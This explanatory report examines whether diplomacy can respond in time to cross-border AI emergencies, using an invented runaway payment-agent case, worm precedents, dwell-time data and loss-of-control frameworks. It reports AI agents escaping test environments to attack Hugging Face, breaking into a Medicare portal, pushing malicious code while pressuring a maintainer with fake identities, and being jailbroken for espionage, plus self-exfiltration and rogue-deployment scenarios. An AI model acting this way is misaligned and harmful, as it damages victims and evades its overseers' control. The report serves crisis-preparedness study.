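# Fast AI emergencies and slow diplomacy

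## The argument that diplomacy is too slow for AI emergencies

When an emergency crosses a border, governments use diplomacy to warn one another, compare what they know and agree on a response. They have international rules on who must tell whom about epidemics and nuclear accidents, but no comparable worldwide rules for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and officials doubt that diplomacy could keep up with an AI emergency, because software can act on computers in many countries within seconds.

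An *AI emergency* is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and delay makes the harm worse. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, sorts possible crises by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen or to topple a government with faked messages and cyberattacks. A system may malfunction, as when an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target. Or so many services may depend on a few AI providers that one failure shuts down banks, hospitals and food distribution at the same time. The gravest malfunctions would end in *loss of control*, which Gruetzemacher (2026), borrowing from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or very costly.

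In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the legal scholar Jon Truby would limit the term "AI emergency" to extraordinary events that risk severe cross-border harm and that no single country could handle alone. But he would include events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, because governments that wait for forensic proof may lose the first critical hours and may never get that proof.

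### An invented case

Suppose a company in country A runs several thousand AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction. The agents chase unpaid invoices for clients abroad and hold valid credentials for the payment systems of countries B, C and D. At 02:00 the company installs a faulty update. The agents begin to send, cancel and resend payment requests in enormous numbers, and when a bank blocks one account, they switch to another.

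By 02:30 card payments are failing in all three countries. Engineers in B take the problem for an ordinary outage and restart their servers. The mistake is plausible, since Truby expects many AI emergencies to look at first like a generic outage or security failure. At 05:00 a supervisor at B's clearing house, which settles payments between banks, notices that the failed requests follow a pattern. Her team spends five hours ruling out a hardware fault and tracing the traffic to a data centre in A. B's central bank now knows what is happening and where it comes from, but it has no contact in A whose job covers AI agents. It calls A's central bank, which refers it to the cybersecurity agency, which refers it to the foreign ministry. The first call between the two governments takes place at 16:00, fourteen hours after the fault.

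The call does not stop the agents. A's officials want to see the logs before they order a company to suspend a lawful business. C suspects a deliberate attack and hesitates to share its data with A. At noon on Wednesday, the four governments agree on the facts and on what A should do. A's ministers then need eight hours to find a legal power and sign an order, and the company's cloud provider cuts the agents off at 22:00.

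The call at 16:00 was a *notification*, in which one government or company tells another that an event has happened. A notification needs no agreement. The talks that ran until noon the next day were a *consultation*, in which governments compare facts and try to agree on what to do. Consultation tends to take longer because any participant can hold it up.

### Adding up the delays

In a diplomatic response to an AI emergency, someone must detect the event, verify what it is, notify the other governments, consult them, decide on a measure and act on it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) divide the task similarly in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud servers, and point out that a government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would be responsible,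 whom to consult and what legal powers it could use to stop the model.

Against these delays stands the *response window*, the time from the start of an event until a given action can no longer prevent a given harm. If each step waits for the one before it, the response succeeds only when

T(detect) + T(verify) + T(notify) + T(consult) + T(decide) + T(act) < W

where each T is the time one step takes and W is the response window. In the invented case, suppose that B's banks must settle the day's balances by 20:00 on Tuesday, and that wages and supplier payments fail if they do not. For the action "cut off the agents" and the harm "missed settlement", W is then 18 hours. The delays, equally invented, are these:

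| Step | What happens | Hours taken | Hours since the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The supervisor spots the pattern | 3 | 3 |
| Verify | Engineers trace the traffic to A | 5 | 8 |
| Notify | B reaches A's government | 6 | 14 |
| Consult | Four governments agree on the facts and the remedy | 20 | 34 |
| Decide | A's ministers sign an order | 8 | 42 |
| Act | The cloud provider cuts off the agents | 2 | 44 |

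The steps add up to 44 hours, so the cut-off comes 26 hours too late. Better engineering in B would not have closed the gap, because the response would still have taken 36 hours with instant detection and verification. The two governments first spoke with four hours of the window left, and the remaining steps took 30 hours.

The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it adds up the time for every step, although some steps can overlap. A's lawyers could have drafted the order while the engineers were still tracing the traffic. The delay would then be the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which is shorter than the sum. Second, it treats the window as fixed, but B's central bank might postpone settlement until midnight, which would add four hours at some cost to the banks. During a real event, nobody would know the length of the window with any confidence, and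 officials would have to decide whether to act early on poor information or wait for better information.

### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the case against diplomacy in an AI emergency runs as follows.

1. Serious AI emergencies do their harm in minutes or hours.
2. Governments need days to notify one another, consult and decide.
3. A process that ends after the harm cannot change the outcome.
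4. So notification and consultation cannot matter in such an emergency, and the response must be automated or delegated.

"Automated" here means that a machine halts the system when some measurement crosses a threshold. "Delegated" means that a named official already has permission to act without asking ministers or foreign governments. Both remedies shorten the total delay by removing whole steps. The final clause also depends on an unstated assumption that a machine or a delegated official would be fast and reliable enough to do better.

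Discussions of AI policy now commonly contrast the slowness of diplomacy with the speed of AI crises. Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, put this most plainly in a speech for the India AI Impact Summit. "In diplomacy, we think in years," Tang said, whereas AI crises unfold in milliseconds. Tang gave the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. AI Safety Asia (2026), which organised the session, described its subject as crises that cross borders "at machine speed".

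Wilkinson and colleagues come closer to the argument's second half. They think multilateral forums that work by consensus will probably move too slowly to help during an emergency, and that an improvised response would also take too long. They want governments to hold emergency powers that switch on automatically under predefined conditions, and developers to build in circuit breakers and "kill switches" that stop or pause a model. Their account of WannaCry, a ransomware attack of May 2017, shows why these measures are attractive. The program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and an independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name.

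Existing and proposed deadlines lend some support to the claim that governments work in days. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An article in Just Security proposes a standing "Rapid Response Network" of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. Its members would bind themselves to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours. A message that took the full 48 hours would have reached A after B's banks had missed their settlement.

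Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as mobilising institutions or containing a deployed model, against a library of AI crisis scenarios. In the great majority of cases, they judged that a government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand. Loss of control looked worst. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one would defeat the whole response. These ratings are the research team's structured opinions, not measurements of government readiness. They cover 13 of 65 capabilities, and no capability received more than two ratings.

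None of these writers accepts the fourth step as it stands. To address the mismatch of speeds, Tang proposes a regional liaison network, a kind of technical hotline for notification. Wilkinson and colleagues expect private back-channels between decision-makers to allow rapid and direct responses during a crisis. Truby wants countries to exchange essential information "in minutes, not days". In a later op-ed, which the Centre for International Law, NUS, summarises in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment under the United Nations. The four-step version is therefore stronger than anything in its usual sources. It is still useful because it shows what someone would have to prove to dismiss diplomacy.

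### Which harm

A serious AI emergency can cause several harms at different times, not only within minutes or hours as the argument claims. The invented case has at least three. The first card payments failed within half an hour, which no government could have prevented. The window for preventing the missed settlement was 18 hours. Suppose also that after 72 hours, firms in B that cannot pay their suppliers begin to close, and banks in a fifth country that lent to them get into difficulty. The 44-hour response comes too late for the settlement but 28 hours before the closures begin.

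Some harms also grow steadily, with no single point after which it is too late to act. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. One of their cases was the mass creation of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Halting such an incident on the second day still protects people who would have become victims on the third, though it comes too late for those harmed on the first. Gomez and colleagues also describe "standing conditions", such as psychological harm from chatbots, which have no clear beginning and therefore no measurable response window.

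The start of an emergency can be just as unclear. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the model's part may take an hour while the disease spreads over weeks. Whether this is a fast emergency depends on whether it begins with the conversation, the pathogen's release or the first patient. If "serious" means "too fast for governments", the premise is true by definition but covers only part of what people fear from AI.

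### Which part of diplomacy

The claim that "governments need days" combines activities that take very different amounts of time. The years Tang refers to are for drafting a treaty, building consensus and ratifying it, which nobody proposes to do while payment systems are failing. The slow forums Wilkinson and colleagues refer to are standing multilateral dialogues. The European deadlines set the maximum time a company can take to report to a regulator. Companies can report sooner, and the rule does not cover calls between governments.

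In the worked example, the time needed for notification can be counted separately from the time needed for consultation. If B had notified A at hour 14, and an official in A had held the power to suspend the agents at once, the response would have taken 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 16 hours, within the 18-hour window. Consultation and ministerial decision took the other 28 hours. Governments can also do part of the work before an event by negotiating an agreement to invoke when one occurs, and those months of negotiation do not count against the window.

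Some of the delay may not come from diplomacy. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents this year involving autonomous agents, finds that in both cases the responsible organisations failed to coordinate, as well as the agents. In the invented case, B's central bank lost six hours because nobody knew whom to call. The speed of diplomacy in ordinary times may also be a poor guide to its speed in an emergency, since Wilkinson and colleagues observe that crises shorten decision timelines and weaken the vetoes that normally slow governments down.

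### Which outcome

Diplomacy cannot undo harm that has already happened, but it can affect an emergency's other outcomes. C suspected an attack. If it had retaliated against A on Tuesday evening, there would have been a conflict between states on top of the payment failure. The call at 16:00 came early enough to influence whether C retaliated.

Recovery has its own timetable. Gomez and colleagues assess whether harm is irreversible in four layers: whether responders can contain the incident, restore control over the system, restore the previous technical state, and restore the previous state of society. Cutting off the agents contains the incident. Banks in three countries would still have to agree which of several million payments were genuine, and that work starts after the period that the four-step argument covers.

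The word "matter" is also imprecise, because a measure can help without deciding the result. In the pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. When the team counted only capabilities that break the chain of events, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. These percentages could easily change because there were so few ratings, but they fit the invented case, where a phone call could warn A, calm C and start the recovery, but only the cloud provider could switch the agents off.

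## How fast AI emergencies would unfold

The first premise of the argument against diplomacy is that serious AI emergencies do their harm in minutes or hours. Tang's description of crises that unfold in milliseconds refers to the speed of the software. An AI agent can send several requests a second, and a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can cross the internet before anyone has read the first alert. But the time a government has to act also depends on how long the harm takes to build up and become permanent, which can be thousands of times longer.

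### Four speeds

*Onset* is how fast an event starts. In the invented case, the agents went wrong at once. *Spread* is how fast the event reaches new computers, companies or countries. In this case, it reached three countries in half an hour. *Accumulation* is how fast the harm grows, such as the number of payments that fail each hour. *Irreversibility* is how soon a given harm becomes impossible to prevent or undo. That point came at 20:00 for the missed settlement and after three days for the closure of firms.

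The response window depends mainly on how fast the damage builds and whether it can be reversed. An event can start in a second, spread in minutes and still leave days to act if the damage builds slowly or engineers can repair it. A slow event can also leave little time to act. A thief may spend weeks preparing to copy a secret file, but once the copy exists, nobody can undo the theft, even if it hurts no one for months.

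The table sorts AI emergencies by the window for one important harm in each.

| Response window | Emergency | Harm a response could still prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | AI agents that set one another off, or code that spreads by itself | The first wave of failures or infections | Observed with ordinary software; reasoning for AI agents |
| Hours to days | Intrusions that AI carries out | Theft of data and attacks on further victims | Observed since 2025 |
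| Weeks to months | Theft of a model's weights | Harmful use of the stolen model | Reasoning |
| Weeks to months | An AI system that persists unnoticed | Growth to a size that people cannot remove | Mostly reasoning, with a partial precedent in 2026 |
| Weeks to months | AI research that AI speeds up | Deployment of models that have outgrown their safeguards | Reasoning |

The premise is true for the first row and the quickest intrusions, but not for the other three rows, which include some of the dangers that worry AI researchers most.

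### Minutes: self-spreading code and interacting agents

The standard example of a computer emergency too fast for people to respond to is SQL Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers running Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) put its doubling time at 8.5 seconds and found that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

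*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer article by the same team, explains this speed. The worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. An infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, so its speed was limited mainly by the capacity of its internet connection. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, and the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes.

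The response window can be calculated from the doubling time. If the number of infected machines doubles every *d* minutes, growing from one machine to *N* takes *d* × log₂(*N*) minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, which is about 16 doublings. Those doublings take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's 8.5 seconds each, and ten hours at Code Red's pace, which is enough time for engineers in several countries to talk to one another. Real outbreaks slow down towards the end, as Slammer did after about three minutes, when its own traffic had clogged the networks it was using.

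Slammer did its harm through congestion, which led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble at an emergency call centre near Seattle. It carried no code for destroying or stealing data. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's packets. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Operators had only minutes to prevent infections, but hours to reduce the disruption. They were also lucky that Slammer used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more damage than the worm.

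The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began when the security company sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed Windows computers running its protection software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC on 19 July and the withdrawal time as 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update hit about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

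CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little more than an hour, but repairing the affected computers took up to ten days. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. It did not revive those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online on 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the repair was essentially complete by then.

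The CrowdStrike case carries over well to AI. A company that supplies AI agents to thousands of customers can update all of them at once, and a bad update could do its damage before anyone withdrew it. Slammer is a weaker guide because a large AI model is far bigger than a worm. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The copy then needs powerful computers to run on. An attacker could get around these limits with a small program that spreads by itself and calls a model hosted elsewhere, but the company hosting the model could then cut off the program's access.

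AI agents might also cause a fast emergency without copying themselves. Gruetzemacher uses the term "cascade event" for a feedback loop or spreading failure among loosely connected AI systems that outruns human oversight, although none of the systems intends it. The runaway payment agents in the invented case nearly fit this definition. Gruetzemacher's evidence is an analogy with flash crashes in financial markets, where simpler trading programs have produced such loops. The analogy makes the scenario plausible but does not show how often general-purpose agents would behave this way or how much harm they would do.

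### Hours to days: intrusions that AI carries out

There is direct evidence of AI-run intrusions. In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model, Claude, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

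Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later, so accounts based on the first version greatly exaggerate the speed.

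Even at several requests per second, an attack took hours. In one example from the full Anthropic report, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in. The human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

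Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and authorities. Ten days is far too slow to protect a single database, but such an investigation can still help during a campaign against 30 organisations, because a warning on the second day may protect a target the attackers have not yet reached. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its description of the campaign may leave out work done with other tools.

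The company's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives several figures for how fast intruders move after they get in. The first three rows below concern suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The last row concerns a Russian-speaking criminal who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model.

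| What the intruders did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Went from first access to bulk theft of data at a business software company | Hours |
| Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers | About 34 hours |
| Attacked about 30 AI companies with similar techniques | About 4 days |

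These times may be shorter than in an ordinary intrusion, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found. At these speeds, a government that takes two days to pass on a warning will be too late to prevent the theft at the first victim. In the case of the 30 AI companies, the same delay would still leave two days to warn the later victims.

Another case in the report suggests that defenders may gain less time from each countermeasure than they did against Slammer. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Slammer never changed, so a single filter worked against every copy.

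People were behind all of these intrusions, but nobody ordered the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. One agent found login credentials and worked out how to make the company's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the same method, and about 700 eventually took part.

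Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is an average of one every 12 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each action. The attack still lasted days, long enough for people to interrupt it if they had known what was happening. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

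Monitoring can be too slow even when it works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) models a typical AI company from public documents and identifies a 30-minute monitoring delay as one weakness, which may be too long given how quickly agents act. At two requests per second, a single agent makes 3,600 requests in half an hour.

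### Weeks to months: theft, persistence and faster research

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission. Thieves could steal them quickly. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, about the size of the trillion-parameter model described above. But finding computers to run the model, removing its safeguards and putting it to use could take weeks or months. Defenders would therefore have only hours to prevent the copying but much longer to prevent the worst uses of the model. This timetable is an inference from how models work, not from an observed catastrophe.

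Developers can also lengthen the first of those windows. Carlucci and colleagues assume that an AI company limits outgoing data, among other protections. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days instead of two hours. The cap would help only if the thief couldn't get around it and somebody noticed the traffic in time.

An AI system running without its owner's knowledge might do little visible harm at first, while it gained access to more computers or copied itself. The danger would depend on *dwell time*, the cybersecurity term for how long an intruder stays inside a system before it is discovered. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly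 had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

METR's finding is about rogue deployments that agents could plausibly start, and a small one might be easy to shut down. The Hugging Face incident is a partial precedent for a rogue deployment that lasts. Forlini reports that the activities leading up to the breach began in May, two months before the attack, and that the agents had turned a file-sharing system into a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. But the agents were still running on their developer's computers. Researchers have so far only reasoned about an AI system that keeps itself running on outside machines for months despite its developer's efforts to remove it.

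AI could also shorten the time available by speeding up AI research, a possibility METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Faster research becomes an emergency if a company deploys a model that its safeguards cannot contain, a mismatch that Carlucci and colleagues list among their hazards. This would develop over months, slower than a worm but faster than diplomacy. If progress doubled in speed, models would advance as much in the year governments spent negotiating a safety procedure as they previously would have in two years.

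### How loss of control changes the timetable

Loss of control can happen abruptly or over years, so it doesn't fit in any one row of the first table. Gruetzemacher sees prevention as the only useful work for cases where regaining control is impossible. Responders need a plan for cases where it is extremely costly, which he divides by cause.

*Accidental* loss of control can happen without any AI system trying to escape oversight, either because several systems interact too quickly for people to intervene or because a society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it can no longer switch it off. In *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to people's countermeasures. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, since disconnecting the systems should stop the trouble. For adversarial loss of control, he recommends increasingly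 severe measures. Officials would authorise each one and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He also defines three severity classes, according to how much disruption to infrastructure the incident would justify.

| Class | Disruption justified | Examples for an accident | Examples for an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, a single data centre | Automatic kill switches; compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems |
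| 1 | Significant restrictions on networks, computing or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; division of national networks | Denial of computing power; a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

In this scheme, speed depends on the cause. Among accidents, a cascade event may be over in minutes, while "slow capture", the gradual loss of human skills and oversight, takes years. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has spread to many computers, when it still depends on machines that people can identify and shut down. He doesn't say how long the window is. Judging by the time needed to copy a large model, it may be hours or days, but this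 is a guess, and the window would be shorter if the system had prepared hiding places in advance.

The scheme is hard to apply when the cause is unclear. In the invented case, a faulty update made the agents switch accounts whenever a bank blocked one, but to an official in country C this would look like an adversary adapting to the country's defences. An official who mistook an accident for an attack could cause hours of unnecessary escalation, while the opposite mistake could lead to reconnecting the systems too early. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important and that his framework does not explain how to do it. He leaves aside detection and verification.

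Gruetzemacher's most severe class of emergency also requires the slowest decision. Shutting down power or production could itself harm billions of people, so he wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, and he generally advises against automatic triggers. Yet he concedes that officials may be unable to reach such confidence quickly.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a company that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sorts these emergencies by outcome into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion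 of economic damage, a figure adapted from an American government assessment of national risks.

The two schemes only partly overlap. Many deviations would fall outside Gruetzemacher's definition because regaining control would be easy. The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation, because the reported damage was mainly stolen data and compromised credentials. Among the most severe outcomes, Gruetzemacher's "impossible" cases include futures in which people survive but never regain control, whereas the playbook's strict category centres on extinction.

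The playbook comes closer to measuring time, because Stix and colleagues rate each scenario on both severity and *persistence*, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. A persistence rating could distinguish a short disaster from one that continues for months, but they could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same figure for economic damage on both scales. Their graph therefore cannot show whether a costly scenario would leave governments an hour or a year to respond.

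Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in a review of 130 works, but judged only 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was $30 billion, well above the limit for a deviation, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. None of the scenarios describes a real event. Carlucci and colleagues considered calculating the probability of catastrophic loss of control but decided against it, partly because there are no past cases.

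## Why detection is often the longest delay

A response window opens when an event starts, even if no one has noticed it. People noticed the runaway payment agents after three hours because card payments were failing. An AI system that copies files or plants code may give no such sign. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of an event until someone able to respond notices it. In cases like these, it can be longer than the time governments take to do everything that follows.

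The words "able to respond" exclude a shopkeeper who notices that a card reader has stopped working but can do nothing about the agents. They also mean that one event can have several detection delays, because a developer that can switch off its model and a victim that can repair its own server may find out weeks apart.

Detecting an AI emergency takes three stages: someone notices an anomaly, such as odd network traffic; someone recognises that an AI system is behind it; and someone judges it serious enough to tell a government. In the six-step formula, the first stage is detection and the second is part of verification. The third has no term of its own, although it can take weeks.

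Fortune (2026) describes an incident that seems to have stalled at that judgement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had targeted a wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks but executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models.

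### What dwell-time figures measure

Cybersecurity companies have long measured one kind of detection delay, called dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes figures every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), its latest report, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to Fixed Intel, the median was 146 days in 2015 and had fallen to 10 by 2023.

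Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. In another 34 per cent, they heard from an outside organisation. The remaining 14 per cent may be victims who heard from the attackers, for instance through a ransom note, a category Mandiant has counted separately in earlier years. The median time to detection was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them, according to longform.social. Good internal monitoring probably explains part of that gap, but intruders who escape a victim's monitoring may also be better at hiding.

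All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose 100 intrusions begin on 1 January. The victims find 30 within 14 days and 30 more later in the year, while 40 are still hidden on 31 December. The median detection time for the 60 known cases is about 14 days, but 70 of the 100 intrusions went undetected for longer than that.

This also makes the trend hard to interpret. If investigators get better at finding old intrusions, cases lasting hundreds of days enter the data and the median rises, even though defences have improved. Ransomware lowers the median because attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, so some of the fall since 2015 may reflect a change in the kinds of crime. Mandiant attributes the latest rise to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring.

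Investigators may not know when an intrusion began. Intruders have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them a hidden way back in. Kutscher points out that an organisation keeping logs for the standard 90 days cannot then see how they got in.

For AI emergencies, the differences between types of intrusion are more useful than the overall median. The median time to detection was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. An AI agent that crashed a service would be more like ransomware, since its victims would see the damage at once. One that kept itself running unnoticed would be more like espionage. If it stayed hidden for 122 days, a government's two days of consultation would add little to the total delay.

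### SolarWinds

The best-known case of slow detection began at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. According to the company, intruders entered its systems on 4 September 2019. In February 2020 they planted a hidden program in the system that built Orion's updates, and from late March customers installed the altered updates, which carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature. About 18,000 customers received them. The intruders went on to exploit far fewer, including, by the White House's count, nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies.

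The planted program waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, then disguised its traffic as Orion's. FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered it while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, 465 days after the attackers first broke in. The next day, the American cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion.

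Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server as early as late May 2020. The department brought in Mandiant and questioned SolarWinds, but nobody worked out the cause for more than six months. The intruders were active inside their victims' networks during that time.

The United States took four months, until April 2021, to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service and impose sanctions. Agencies had disconnected the software long before then, so a faster accusation would not have protected them.

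The SolarWinds hack is a good comparison for an AI system that deliberately hides, although no known AI system has concealed itself so patiently. The comparison doesn't suit malfunctions, because a faulty agent has no reason to disguise its traffic. Its developer also usually has records of what it did, though these help only if somebody reads them.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, had the task of researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the Medicare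 website, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

The table uses Australian dates. Accounts that put the break-in on 18 June use the American date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
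| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

The public knew by 24 September, when Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement.

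The prime minister's office didn't know about the break-in for 92 days, and OpenAI didn't record it for the first 54. Its security team found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI was doing that review because of the Hugging Face attack in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that attack, the break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer.

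OpenAI then waited 29 days, or more if its staff knew before 12 August. It wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the break-ins and the response. A hotline would not have shortened this wait, because OpenAI could have sent its email in August. A legal reporting deadline might have, but it could not have shortened the preceding 54 days unless OpenAI already knew about the break-ins.

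The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and then the agency's engineers had to confirm the flaw existed. A direct line to the Signals Directorate could have saved about five of those days.

It is less clear what an earlier warning would have prevented. The break-in seems to have lasted about an hour, far too short for any government to stop it. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But the flaw still existed when the agency's engineers tested it in September, so another intruder could have used it during those 12 weeks. An email in August would have shortened that period by a month.

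### The British test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

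In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise started checking the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

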